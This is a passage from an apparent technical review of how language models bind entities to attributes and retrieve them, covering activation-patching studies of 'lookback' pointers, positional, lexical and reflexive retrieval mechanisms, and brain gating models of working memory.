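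The names of the head groups are based mainly on patching experiments. In one, the target text described a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a question about Box X. The source text had other objects and box letters, and its question was about the third box, which held a computer. Patching from the source into the target should change the answer to "computer" if the heads carry the object, or to "cross", the third object in the target text and the answer to neither question, if they carry the position. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried the position. The tests did not reveal what the Structure Readers carry, so their name reflects only where they attend.

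When the researchers replaced the output of every head except these with its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing would give 14%, and keeping random sets of heads instead gave about zero. But removing any one group lowered performance more in this reduced model than in the full one, so the full model has other heads that contribute to the task.

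The researchers also tested what "position" means here by patching the Position Transmitters and varying the source text. Each figure is the share of answers that changed to the predicted object.

| Change to the source text | Share |
|---|---|
| Extra words between an object and its box | 0.38 |
| Unrelated words at the start | 0.35 |
| An extra object and box at the start | 0.25 |
| Extra boxes mentioned before the right statement | 0.20 |
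| "The wheel is not in Box G" as the right statement | 0.18 |
| "Box C contains the disk", reversing the usual order | 0.16 |

Extra words matter less than extra boxes, which fits a count of items better than a count of tokens. The last two rows suggest that the signal depends on how the text relates the object to the box as well as on order. But even the best of these shares is modest with seven objects to choose from, and the researchers present this as early evidence.

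The same heads account for most of the performance on the box task in versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, which score 82%. Copying the outputs of these versions' Value Fetchers into the original model raised its accuracy to the same level. Fine-tuning therefore improved the existing lookup without replacing it.

### The lookback

Prakash and colleagues describe a general form of this lookup, which they call a lookback. It has four steps:

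1. A token early in the text receives a reference, such as the ordering ID "second character".
2. Attention copies the reference to another token. This copy is the address. Beside it, in the same residual stream, is the information that the model may need later, called the payload.
3. Attention copies the same reference to the token where the answer is needed. This copy is the pointer.
4. At that later token, an attention head turns the pointer into a query. At the earlier token, it turns the address into a key. The two match, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload through its values.

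The pointer and the address only need a large dot product after the head multiplies one by its query matrix and the other by its key matrix, so they can be different vectors. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that the binding vectors at a name and its country differ somewhat.

Prakash and colleagues studied lookbacks in short stories about what people believe. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model is instructed to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

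As the model reads the story, it marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. It then uses two lookbacks.

The model uses the character and object to look up an ordering ID. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where together they form an address. The payload stored beside this address is the ID "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, these words get the same two IDs from their earlier mentions, and the model copies both IDs to the final token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so an attention head copies the payload to the final token, which does not yet hold the word "coffee" itself.

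The ordering ID "second drink" now acts as a pointer. It matches the same ID stored as an address at the token "coffee", where the payload this time is the word itself. An attention head copies the word, and the model answers "coffee".

A small calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than real activations, illustrates the match in the first lookback. Each address lists the character's order and then the object's, with 1 for "first" and −1 for "second". The address at "beer" is therefore (1, 1), and the address at "coffee" is (−1, −1).

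| Question about | Pointer | Pointer · address at "beer" | Pointer · address at "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the bottle | (1, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Carla and the cup | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 |
| Bob and the cup | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row neither drink matches, and the right answer is "unknown" because Bob did not see what went into the cup. The drink is role-addressable in the sense that the calculation does not use the drinks themselves. If Carla had poured tea, the pointer and the address would not change, and the lookup would return "tea".

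### Evidence from Llama-3-70B

Prakash and colleagues tested each part of this account in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 cases that the model answers correctly without a patch. In the clearest experiment, they copied the activation at the final token from the run on a source story into the run on a target story, one layer at a time. In the target story, Carla comes second and the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla and her cup come first, the drinks are new, and the answer is "tea".

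If that activation holds the answer word, the patched model should output "tea". If it holds the ID "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the target story and output "beer", which is not the correct answer in either story. Patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the final token holds a reference first and the word later, and the second lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

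To find the address and payload of the first lookback, the researchers used a source story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same drink in the source story. The word at each token stayed the same, but its ordering IDs changed. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 flipped the answer from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the pointer still matched the IDs of the second character and object, which were now at "beer".

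A third experiment swapped the IDs at their source, the names and containers in the story. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer flipped for patches at layers 20 to 34. When they let the model recompute those activations from the changed source, the answer mostly stayed the same. This is expected if the address and the pointer are copies of one source, because changing the source changes both and they still match. The double swap in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment restored the original answers for the same reason.

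| Information | Token | Layers where a patch works |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of characters and containers | Names and containers in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the first lookback | Drinks | 33–38 |
| Ordering ID of the drink, as pointer | Final token | 34–52 |
| Answer word | Final token | After 56 |

The boundary between the two lookbacks is less certain than it appears in the table. A patch at the final token would also give "beer" if that token still held the IDs of Carla and the cup, because those IDs would also lead to the first drink. Some of the effect from layer 34 onwards could therefore come from the first pointer. Patches at the drinks still work up to layer 38, which also suggests this. This ambiguity doesn't affect the change from reference to word, because "beer" and "tea" are different answers.

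The researchers repeated the main patches on only a small subspace of each activation. They learned which directions to include by training on separate examples, with the answer that the lookback account predicts as the target. These patches worked at the same layers as the full patches, so the references take up only part of each activation.

A third lookback appeared when the story added that one character could see what the other did. The model then has to give the observer a belief about the other character's container. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. A lookback would produce this gap because patching only one place pairs a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse, and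 the two don't match. It is still unclear what the payload contains, but Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the ordering ID of the character being watched.

### Checks on other models and texts

Prakash and colleagues ran the same experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found the same sequence of steps. They patched only whole activations in these models, because the subspace tests would have needed too much computing power. The result shows that the same kinds of information appear at the same kinds of tokens, but it gives little evidence about how compactly the two models encode the references. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks.

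Llama-3-70B gave similar results on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories about beliefs. Patching the final token redirected the lookup at layers 33 to 51 and transferred the answer itself after layer 59. However, the subspaces that held the pointer were quite different from those in the restaurant stories. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both cases but write the pointer in different directions. Feng and Steinhardt found more overlap when they moved labels from one task to another, but their labels were on words in the passage, while this comparison concerns the final token.

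These checks cover a narrow range of models and texts. Of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tried, only the three they analysed scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom, so the results do not explain how weaker models fail. The restaurant stories mention each container's contents only once and never change them. The stories also have at most three characters, so they do not test the middle of long lists, where *Mixing Mechanisms* found that lookup by order becomes unreliable.

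### Which parts of the query and key match

The patches locate pointers and addresses in the residual stream, but they do not directly show which part of a query interacts with which part of a key, because an attention score is a single number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to break the score down.

For a given query *q*, they choose one key that matches it in some feature, such as an ordering ID, and one that does not, and keep everything else about the two keys the same. For each pair they form the grid *q k*ᵀ, which contains every number in the query multiplied by every number in the key. They average the grids over many examples and subtract:

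Δ*C* = average of *q k*ᵀ when the feature matches − average of *q k*ᵀ when it does not

Anything that does not depend on the match cancels out. Singular value decomposition of Δ*C* gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and the corresponding directions in the keys. The number of large singular values indicates how many dimensions the feature takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on a single attention head that they had trained to find a payload by matching two known features. They swapped the correct token's key with another token's key, but only in the recovered directions. This moved all of the attention to the other token, while swapping the same number of random directions had much less effect. They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct and identified low-dimensional subspaces for binding in the queries and keys.

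The lookback account requires this kind of match, between a pointer in a few directions of the query and an address in a few directions of the key. But the method depends on the experimenter's choice of feature. It recovers whatever distinguishes the matching keys from the others, even if the model divides the information differently. It also becomes less accurate when a head has too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

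### How a lookback differs from an induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated phrases. If a text contains "green lantern" and "green" appears again later, an earlier head has copied "green" onto the token "lantern". At the second "green", the induction head attends to "lantern" because that token carries the copy, and predicts "lantern" as the next token.

Prakash and colleagues point out that induction heads and lookbacks differ in what they copy and where. With an induction head, information about the first "green" moves only to the token after it. The second "green" needs no copy because the same word is already there to form the query. In a lookback, the model copies one reference to both the token that stores the payload and the token that has to retrieve it. The final token in the restaurant stories is the colon after "Answer", which has nothing in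 common with Carla or the cup until attention brings their IDs there.

The patch at the final token also distinguishes a search by word from a search by place in the order. The source and target questions both concern Carla and the cup, so if the search at the final token had used those words, the patch would have left the search unchanged and the answer would have stayed "coffee". The answer changed to "beer", so the search at those layers was for a place in the order.

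This difference affects what each mechanism can answer. An induction head works only when the answer directly follows a repeated word. The box task is designed to prevent this, and in the stories several words separate "Carla" from "coffee".

### The same pointer in models that read images

Objects in an image have no order of mention, so a vision-language model that looks things up in the same way needs a different kind of reference. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that these models use an object's location in the image. One set of heads computes the location, and a second set uses it to retrieve the object's features.

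Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced this process in more detail in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Each image was a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers patched activations between runs with different images and questions, chosen so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter.

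At the colon where the answer begins, patches up to layer 20 changed almost nothing. At layers 23 to 29, the model chose the panel that was correct in the source image, but gave that panel's letter from its own image. From layer 30 onwards, it repeated the source run's letter in at least 95% of cases. The final token in Llama-3-70B also held first a pointer and then the answer.

Gandikota and colleagues found three groups of attention heads responsible for this. The last column shows how often patching a group made the model answer from the source's panel.

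| Group | Heads and layers | Where they act | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | 16, layers 15–21 | "star" in the question | Find the panel with the star | 85.9% |
| Relay heads | 16, mostly layers 19–23 | The colon | Copy the pointer from "star" | 87.5% |
| Gaze heads | 32, layers 19–34 | The colon | Look at the panel and copy its letter | 74.0% |

Random heads from the same layers as the binding heads and the gaze heads had an effect in at most 0.1% of cases. The heads' roles resemble those in the box task, where one group of heads computes a position, another moves it to the final token and a third retrieves the object.

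Patching queries and keys separately showed that the binding heads find the panel using queries that encode the request and keys that encode what is in each panel. Patching the source's queries into eight heads at the word "star" made the model look for the source's shape in the original image in 81.0% of cases. Patching the source's keys into eight heads made it look for the star in the source's layout in 83.1% of cases. The same heads also worked when the question named a colour instead of a shape.

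The pointer then affects the answer through the gaze heads' queries. When the researchers inserted the source's pointer at "star" but kept the gaze heads' queries unchanged, the model gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. The same step occurs in a lookback, where a reference at the final token becomes a query that a head uses to attend to the payload.

The mechanism in the image task only partly matches the full lookback. In the restaurant stories, the model has to copy the IDs of a character and a container to the drink token before it can use them to find the drink. In the image task, the pointer specifies a region, and the keys of the image tokens match it by their position in the image. The study does not show a separate step that copies a reference onto the token holding the letter, and this step may be unnecessary because every part of the image already has a location. Gandikota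 and colleagues found binding, relay and gaze heads in every size of Qwen3-VL they tested, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

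## When does retrieval rely on something other than the binding vector?

Order of mention is enough to tell two or three pairs apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, ICLR 2026) tested lists of up to 20 statements and found that models combine three ways of finding an answer. Suppose a text lists what four people love, ending with "Tim loves tea", and then asks what Tim loves.

- The **positional mechanism** uses the ordering ID. Tim's statement is the fourth, so it returns the food in the fourth statement.
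- The **lexical mechanism** uses the word in the question. It returns the food whose token carries a record of "Tim".
- The **reflexive mechanism** uses a pointer to the answer word itself. It returns "tea" if "tea" is in the text.

The positional mechanism is the most role-like, because its pointer encodes "fourth" whatever the name and the food are. The lexical pointer depends on the entity's content but not on the value, so it would return whatever food the text paired with Tim. "What Tim loves" is still a role, but its address is a name instead of an abstract index. The reflexive pointer depends on the value, so this last step is content-addressable. If coffee replaced the tea, a pointer to "tea" would match nothing.

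### One patch, three different answers

In an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of texts that make them disagree:

| | Target text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
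| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They patched the final token of the target run with its activation from the source run, at the last layer before retrieval, when the token should hold a pointer but not yet a food. The source question is about Ann, who comes second and loves pie, so the patch could carry any of three pointers:

| Mechanism | Pointer in the patch | Answer in the target text |
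|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

### Lists of 20 statements

The study covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. It tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. One was the familiar boxes task. In the other nine, each statement links three things, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

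With 20 statements, the models followed the positional pointer almost exclusively when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The rest followed the lexical or reflexive pointer, or came from a statement near the one at the positional pointer, for example the ninth or eleventh instead of the tenth. The ordering signal in the middle of a long list is therefore imprecise, but it still indicates an approximate position. Probes of the activations also showed that the first and last statements were easy to tell apart, while the middle ones overlapped.

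The positional mechanism became weaker in the middle of the list as the number of statements rose from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter ones with filler to the length of a 20-statement list. The pattern hardly changed, so the number of statements matters more than the length of the text. The results were also much the same when each statement used one of 12 different phrasings.

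The 20% figure measures how often the model follows the positional pointer when the patch makes the three pointers disagree, not how often models answer such questions correctly. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with one of the other two, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer they shared. In a normal text, the other two pointers can therefore compensate for an imprecise positional pointer.

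### When the answer comes before the queried word

In the middle of the list, word order determines which of the other two mechanisms the models use. They relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last of the three items in its statement, on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first, and on both when it was the second.

The reason is that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As the model reads "Tim loves tea", it can copy a record of "Tim" forward to "tea". That record later serves as the address for the question "What does Tim love?" For the question "Who loves tea?", a lexical lookup would need a record of "tea" at the token "Tim", but the model has not yet read "tea" when it computes that token. It needs a longer route:

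1. While reading the statement, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" onto the token "tea".
2. When the question mentions tea, that token attends to the earlier "tea" and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer moves to the final token, where an attention head uses it to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. On questions whose answer comes first, they blocked the queried word's attention to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, which reduced accuracy to 6%. On box questions whose answer comes last, they blocked the queried word's attention to every object and box in the list, in every layer, and accuracy stayed at 90%. A lexical lookup can start from the word in the question, whereas a reflexive lookup must first get its pointer from the list.

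A simpler explanation for the answer "pie" in the patching experiment is that the patched activation might already contain the answer, with no pointer involved. To test this, the researchers changed the source text so that its answer was absent from the target text. In the food example, the source text would say that Ann loves cod, and the target text would not mention cod. The model should then output "cod" if the patch carried the answer, whereas a pointer would have nothing to match in the target text.

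The model did not give the absent word, "cod", so the patch carried a pointer. A general tendency not to name things the text doesn't mention can't explain this result, because the model did give "cod" when the researchers patched one layer later, after retrieval.

### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt had already found one task that did not fit their binding IDs. The model had to classify a film review as positive or negative, with the lettered answer options listed before the review. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this format, so they used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one example, the target text listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the source text listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive".

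Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the end of each line in the source text to the same place in the target text. Copying only the end of the option word and the space after it was enough to switch the letters in almost all cases. Because these tokens and the order of the options are the same in both texts, the patch should have changed nothing if the activations held only the option and an abstract ID. They conclude that the model stores the letter together with its option, and call this direct binding.

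Later work suggests that direct binding may be an early observation of the reflexive mechanism. The answer here is the letter, which comes before the option. In that order, a lexical lookup is impossible and models rely on the reflexive mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a very similar swap on the box task to locate reflexive pointers. Both letters appear in both of Feng and Steinhardt's texts, so their test cannot distinguish a stored letter from a pointer to that letter. A source text with a letter absent from the target would distinguish the two, as the cod test did.

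Not all models handle multiple-choice questions this way either. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the more common format, where the question comes before the options. They trained probes to read the model's choice from its activations, then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in order. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the chosen option's position in the list, but not its new letter. They could read the letter only near the point where the model gives its answer.

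The model seems to look up the answer by order, first selecting a place and then finding the letter there. The causal evidence is weaker. When Wong and colleagues patched the directions that the probes had found, they saw almost no effect at the end of the options and a strong effect just before the answer. The early signal may be a by-product, or the model may use it in a form that the probes miss.

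### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which predicts how a model divides its probability among the possible answers after a patch. The score of the answer in statement *i* is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the statements to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. The first term is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on i_P, so nearby statements also gain some score. Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each raise the score of a single statement. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on where in the list that statement is. The width of the bell curve also varies along a list of *n* statements:

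σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers fitted the weights and α, β and γ to the model's behaviour. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

The example of Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim shows why the width matters. The positional pointer leads to the second statement, the lexical one to the first and the reflexive one to the third. Let the weights be 5, 2 and 0.5 in that order (invented numbers), and compare a wide curve with a narrow one:

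| Answer | Score, σ = 1 | Probability | Score, σ = 0.4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale (lexical) | 3.21 | 0.64 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| jam (positional) | 1.99 | 0.19 | 4.99 | 0.92 |
| pie (reflexive) | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| tea (no pointer) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The weights are the same in both cases. With the narrow curve, which resembles those at the ends of a long list, position determines the answer by a wide margin. The wide curve, which resembles those in the middle, spreads the positional score over several statements, so the lexical pointer determines the answer instead.

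The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's probabilities on the music task with 20 statements. They ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three pointers and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how similar each version of the formula is to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The columns give the answer's position in its statement.

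| Version | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

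The full formula has an average similarity of 0.95. The version with one exact position, which represents the earlier view that models retrieve by order alone, averages 0.44, below the score of about 0.5 for giving every statement equal probability. This comparison understates how useful order is, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one statement gets no credit for near misses, which are common in the middle of the list. When a prediction based on position alone can spread its probability over neighbouring statements, similarity rises to between 0.69 and 0.84, and to between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the improvement over the earlier view therefore comes from treating order as approximate, and the rest comes from adding the words.

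The formula describes average behaviour and cannot predict which answer the model will give in a single case. It also leaves out some interactions between pointers. The lexical pointer had more effect when it led to a statement near the positional pointer's, and less when it led to one near the reflexive pointer's.

An attention head could produce such a sum directly, because its score adds every kind of match between a query and a key. Lee and colleagues found separate subspaces for order and word identity within single heads of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using texts with nine boxes. The order subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the word-identity subspace had nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it.

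### Filler text and long contexts

To make the box task more like real documents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", between its 20 statements. They gradually increased this filler to 500 tokens between neighbouring statements, or about 10,000 in total, and repeated the patches on Gemma-2-2B.

The mixture stayed much the same when filler made the text ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional mechanism and the near misses gained slightly. The positional signal also became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first statement, and was stronger in the second half.

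The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from its beginning or end. In their explanation, the model depends more on order just as order becomes less reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment used one small model and an artificial list. The damage also covered most of the first half of the list, not just the middle, so it only partly matches the known effect.

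### Models that encode position differently

The nine models in these experiments all use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding of position between layers, and Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, found that this changes the mixture. They repeated the patches on 22 models, using all ten tasks and every choice of which item to ask for. In each of the 13 models with standard rotary embeddings throughout, the positional mechanism was the most common of the three. In each of the nine others, the most common was either the lexical or the reflexive one. These are four of the models, with the percentage of answers that followed each mechanism:

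| Model | Position encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same in all layers | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same in all layers | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Varies | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Varies | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 |

These models also differ in their training data and in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra ran a controlled comparison on three small models that another group had trained in the same way. The first had rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and no position encoding in the other half of its layers. On the box task, the positional share was 17.6% in the first model, 19.4% in the second and 10.0% in the third.

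A likely cause is that the third model represents order less clearly. A probe identified a box's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy in the first model but only 82.7% in the third, while accuracy for the object in the box was about 99% in both. In the third model, the layers that can attend to the whole text receive no direct information about position, which may make it harder to keep a consistent count.

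The third model also did better than the first on one long-text task and worse on another. When a text stored several numbers under one key and the model had to list them all, the third model scored 80.8% and the first 35.0%. When the text contained four keys that shared two of their four words, and the model had to return the number for one of them, the third model scored 57.4% and the first 84.6%. A lookup that uses words as addresses would be expected to confuse similar keys. But the mixture of mechanisms is not the only cause of the gap on this second task, because the second model relied on position at least as much as the first and still scored lower, at 75.4%.

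### What this leaves of retrieval by role

In most of these results, the model still retrieves by role. The positional and lexical pointers both return whatever value currently fills the role, since the patched model answered with the jam or ale of the target text rather than pie, the source answer. The reflexive mechanism retrieves partly by role. Its last step depends on the answer word, but the model first has to use the word in the question to find the pointer to the answer word, and this step would return a pointer to whoever loves tea.

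For longer lists, the activations at an attribute must hold a usable record of the entity, since lexical lookup requires one. This contradicts Feng and Steinhardt's stronger claim that those activations hold no such record.

Their patches could easily have missed it. When they replaced "Thailand" with "Peru" from a passage about Dan, the new activations may well have included a record of Dan. A question about Bob would not match that record, so the abstract ID would determine the answer. Similarly, when Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a pointer to a name that the target text did not contain, the model relied on position instead.

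The label swaps are better evidence for the abstract ID. They used averaged differences, which would have left any record of a particular name in place, yet the answers still changed almost every time. In texts with two pairs, the abstract signal was evidently much stronger than any record of the names.

A model may also learn to do without an abstract signal. Li and Webb trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. When every token could fill either role, swapping the abstract signals for A and B changed the answer in 98% of trials. When each token had filled only one role during training, the swap almost never did. These models were still nearly perfect on new examples that kept the tokens in their usual roles, but some failed when the tokens changed roles.

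## How do models of the brain store a value under a role?

A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token, so it can select what matters after the question comes. Human working memory holds only a few items, so the brain has to choose what to store and what to replace. In *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly describe two conflicting demands on working memory, which has to hold information steadily despite distractions but also take in new information quickly. For example, a driver following directions to a dentist has to remember the destination for the whole trip but update the next turn every few minutes.

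Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can keep firing after a stimulus is gone. In most of these models, groups of neurons sustain this activity by exciting one another. Hazy and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on monkeys in which blocking one type of receptor on these neurons stopped the sustained firing and impaired spatial memory. But a group of neurons that resists distractions is also harder to update with useful new information.

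Gating models add a control that switches between holding and updating. In its simplest form,

new content = *g* × input + (1 − *g*) × old content

With *g* = 0 the memory keeps its old content, and with *g* = 1 the input replaces it. If a single *g* controls the whole memory, the driver can't replace the next turn without also losing the destination, so selective updating needs a separate *g* for each item. Some early proposals couldn't update selectively because they treated the chemical messenger dopamine as the gate, and dopamine would probably affect the whole prefrontal cortex at once.

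### Stripes, Go signals and NoGo signals

O'Reilly and Frank (2006) proposed in *Making Working Memory Work* that the basal ganglia provide these separate gates. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help start and suppress movements. In the model, they also start or suppress the storing of an item, which is treated as an internal action.

The model's memory addresses are stripes, clusters of prefrontal neurons with dense connections inside each cluster and sparse ones between clusters. Kriete, Noelle and colleagues (2013), in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia*, cite anatomical studies that found such patches, as well as loops that connect them to distinct regions of the basal ganglia. Each stripe in the model has its own loop and therefore its own gate. An update has four steps:

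1. While the gate is closed, the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus, a structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. The stripe holds its content by mutual excitation.
2. The stripe's Go neurons fire. They are in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from the cortex.
3. The Go neurons suppress the inhibitory output of the basal ganglia, which releases the thalamus in that loop.
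4. The thalamus excites the stripe, which takes in the current input. The gate then closes and the stripe holds the new item.

NoGo neurons oppose the third step and keep the thalamus inhibited. One loop can open while the others stay closed. The Go signal determines when and where the cortex stores something, but it contains none of the stored information, so the same signal can trigger storage of any item the stripe can represent.

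The model learns which gates to open, and when, from dopamine, which signals the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If the expected reward was 0.5 and the model received 1, the difference of +0.5 strengthens the Go signals that contributed. If it received nothing, the difference of −0.5 strengthens NoGo signals instead. Storing an item leads to a reward only later, when a task requires that item. The model therefore also learns which stored items tend to precede a reward, and produces a dopamine signal as soon as it stores one of them.

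O'Reilly and Frank tested this on a task with two store commands and two matching recall commands. A sequence might require the model to store one item under the first command and another under the second, ignore some distractors, and then recall either item. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021) report in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* that the model learned to put the two items in separate stripes and read out the right one. Models that can't gate items selectively fail this task, because the order of storage and recall is unpredictable.

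### Updating one stripe and leaving the other

Input gates control what enters a stripe. To read out the right item, the model also needs output gates, which select the stored items that can influence the response. A stripe keeps its item while its output gate is closed, but the item doesn't affect behaviour.

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank adapted the store-and-recall task for people and called it reference-back-2. On each trial, a letter (X or O) or a symbol (% or #) appears in a coloured frame. The participant compares a letter with the current reference letter, or a symbol with the current reference symbol, and answers "same" or "different". If the frame is red, the new item then becomes the reference for its category; if it is blue, the references stay as they are. Traylor and colleagues later trained transformers on a text version of the task.

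Suppose that one stripe holds the letter O and another holds the symbol %. The model handles four trials as follows:

| Stimulus | Output gate that opens | Comparison | Answer | Letter stripe afterwards | Symbol stripe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, red | Letter | X with O | Different | X | % |
| #, blue | Symbol | # with % | Different | X | % |
| X, blue | Letter | X with X | Same | X | % |
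| #, red | Symbol | # with % | Different | X | # |

On the first trial, the letter stripe releases O for the comparison and then takes in X. Both gates of the symbol stripe stay closed, so it keeps %. On the second trial, the symbol # reaches the visual system just as X did, but the blue frame leads to a NoGo signal and the symbol stripe still keeps %. The answer on the third trial depends on the update on the first trial.

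Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank call this memory content-addressable because the stimulus's category selects the stripe. But the category doesn't determine which letter is retrieved. A new letter opens the same output gate whether the stripe holds X or O, so the lookup is by the role "current reference letter".

### A pointer from one stripe to another

The letter stripe in this task only has to hold an X or an O. Sentences are harder, because almost any noun can be the agent (who acts) or the patient (who or what the action affects). Kriete and colleagues consider a model with one set of stripes for agents and another for patients. What it learns about "girl" as an agent does not help with "girl" as a patient, because different neurons represent the word in each role. If "girl" was never an agent during training, the agent stripes could not learn the word. Li and Webb's small transformers had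 a similar problem when tokens that had always filled one role appeared in the other.

Kriete and colleagues' solution is indirection, which programmers know as the use of pointers. The stripe for a role doesn't store the word. It stores the address of another stripe, which does. After the sentence "Bob ate steak", the memory might look like this:

| Role stripe | Address stored there | Word in the filler stripe at that address |
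|---|---|---|
| Agent | Filler stripe 1 | Bob |
| Verb | Filler stripe 2 | ate |
| Patient | Filler stripe 3 | steak |

To store "ate", the network receives the word, its role and an instruction to store it. An input gate lets the word into filler stripe 2, and another lets the address "filler stripe 2" into the verb stripe. To recall the patient, the network receives the role and an instruction to recall. The output gate of the patient stripe opens and releases the address "filler stripe 3". This address activates the Go neurons for the output gate of filler stripe 3, which opens and releases "steak".

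If the sentence had been "Bob ate soup", the patient stripe could hold the same address, and only the content of filler stripe 3 would differ. The network can therefore handle a word in a role that is new for that word, as long as it has learned to store the word somewhere and to use that address.

The tensor product representation also separates roles from fillers, by multiplying their vectors. Kriete and colleagues object to fixed operations of this kind as an account of the brain because there is little anatomical or physiological evidence for the special circuits such operations would need. They also argue that an operation that works equally well for every combination of role and filler can't easily explain why people sometimes fail with unfamiliar ones.

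### Ten words in three roles

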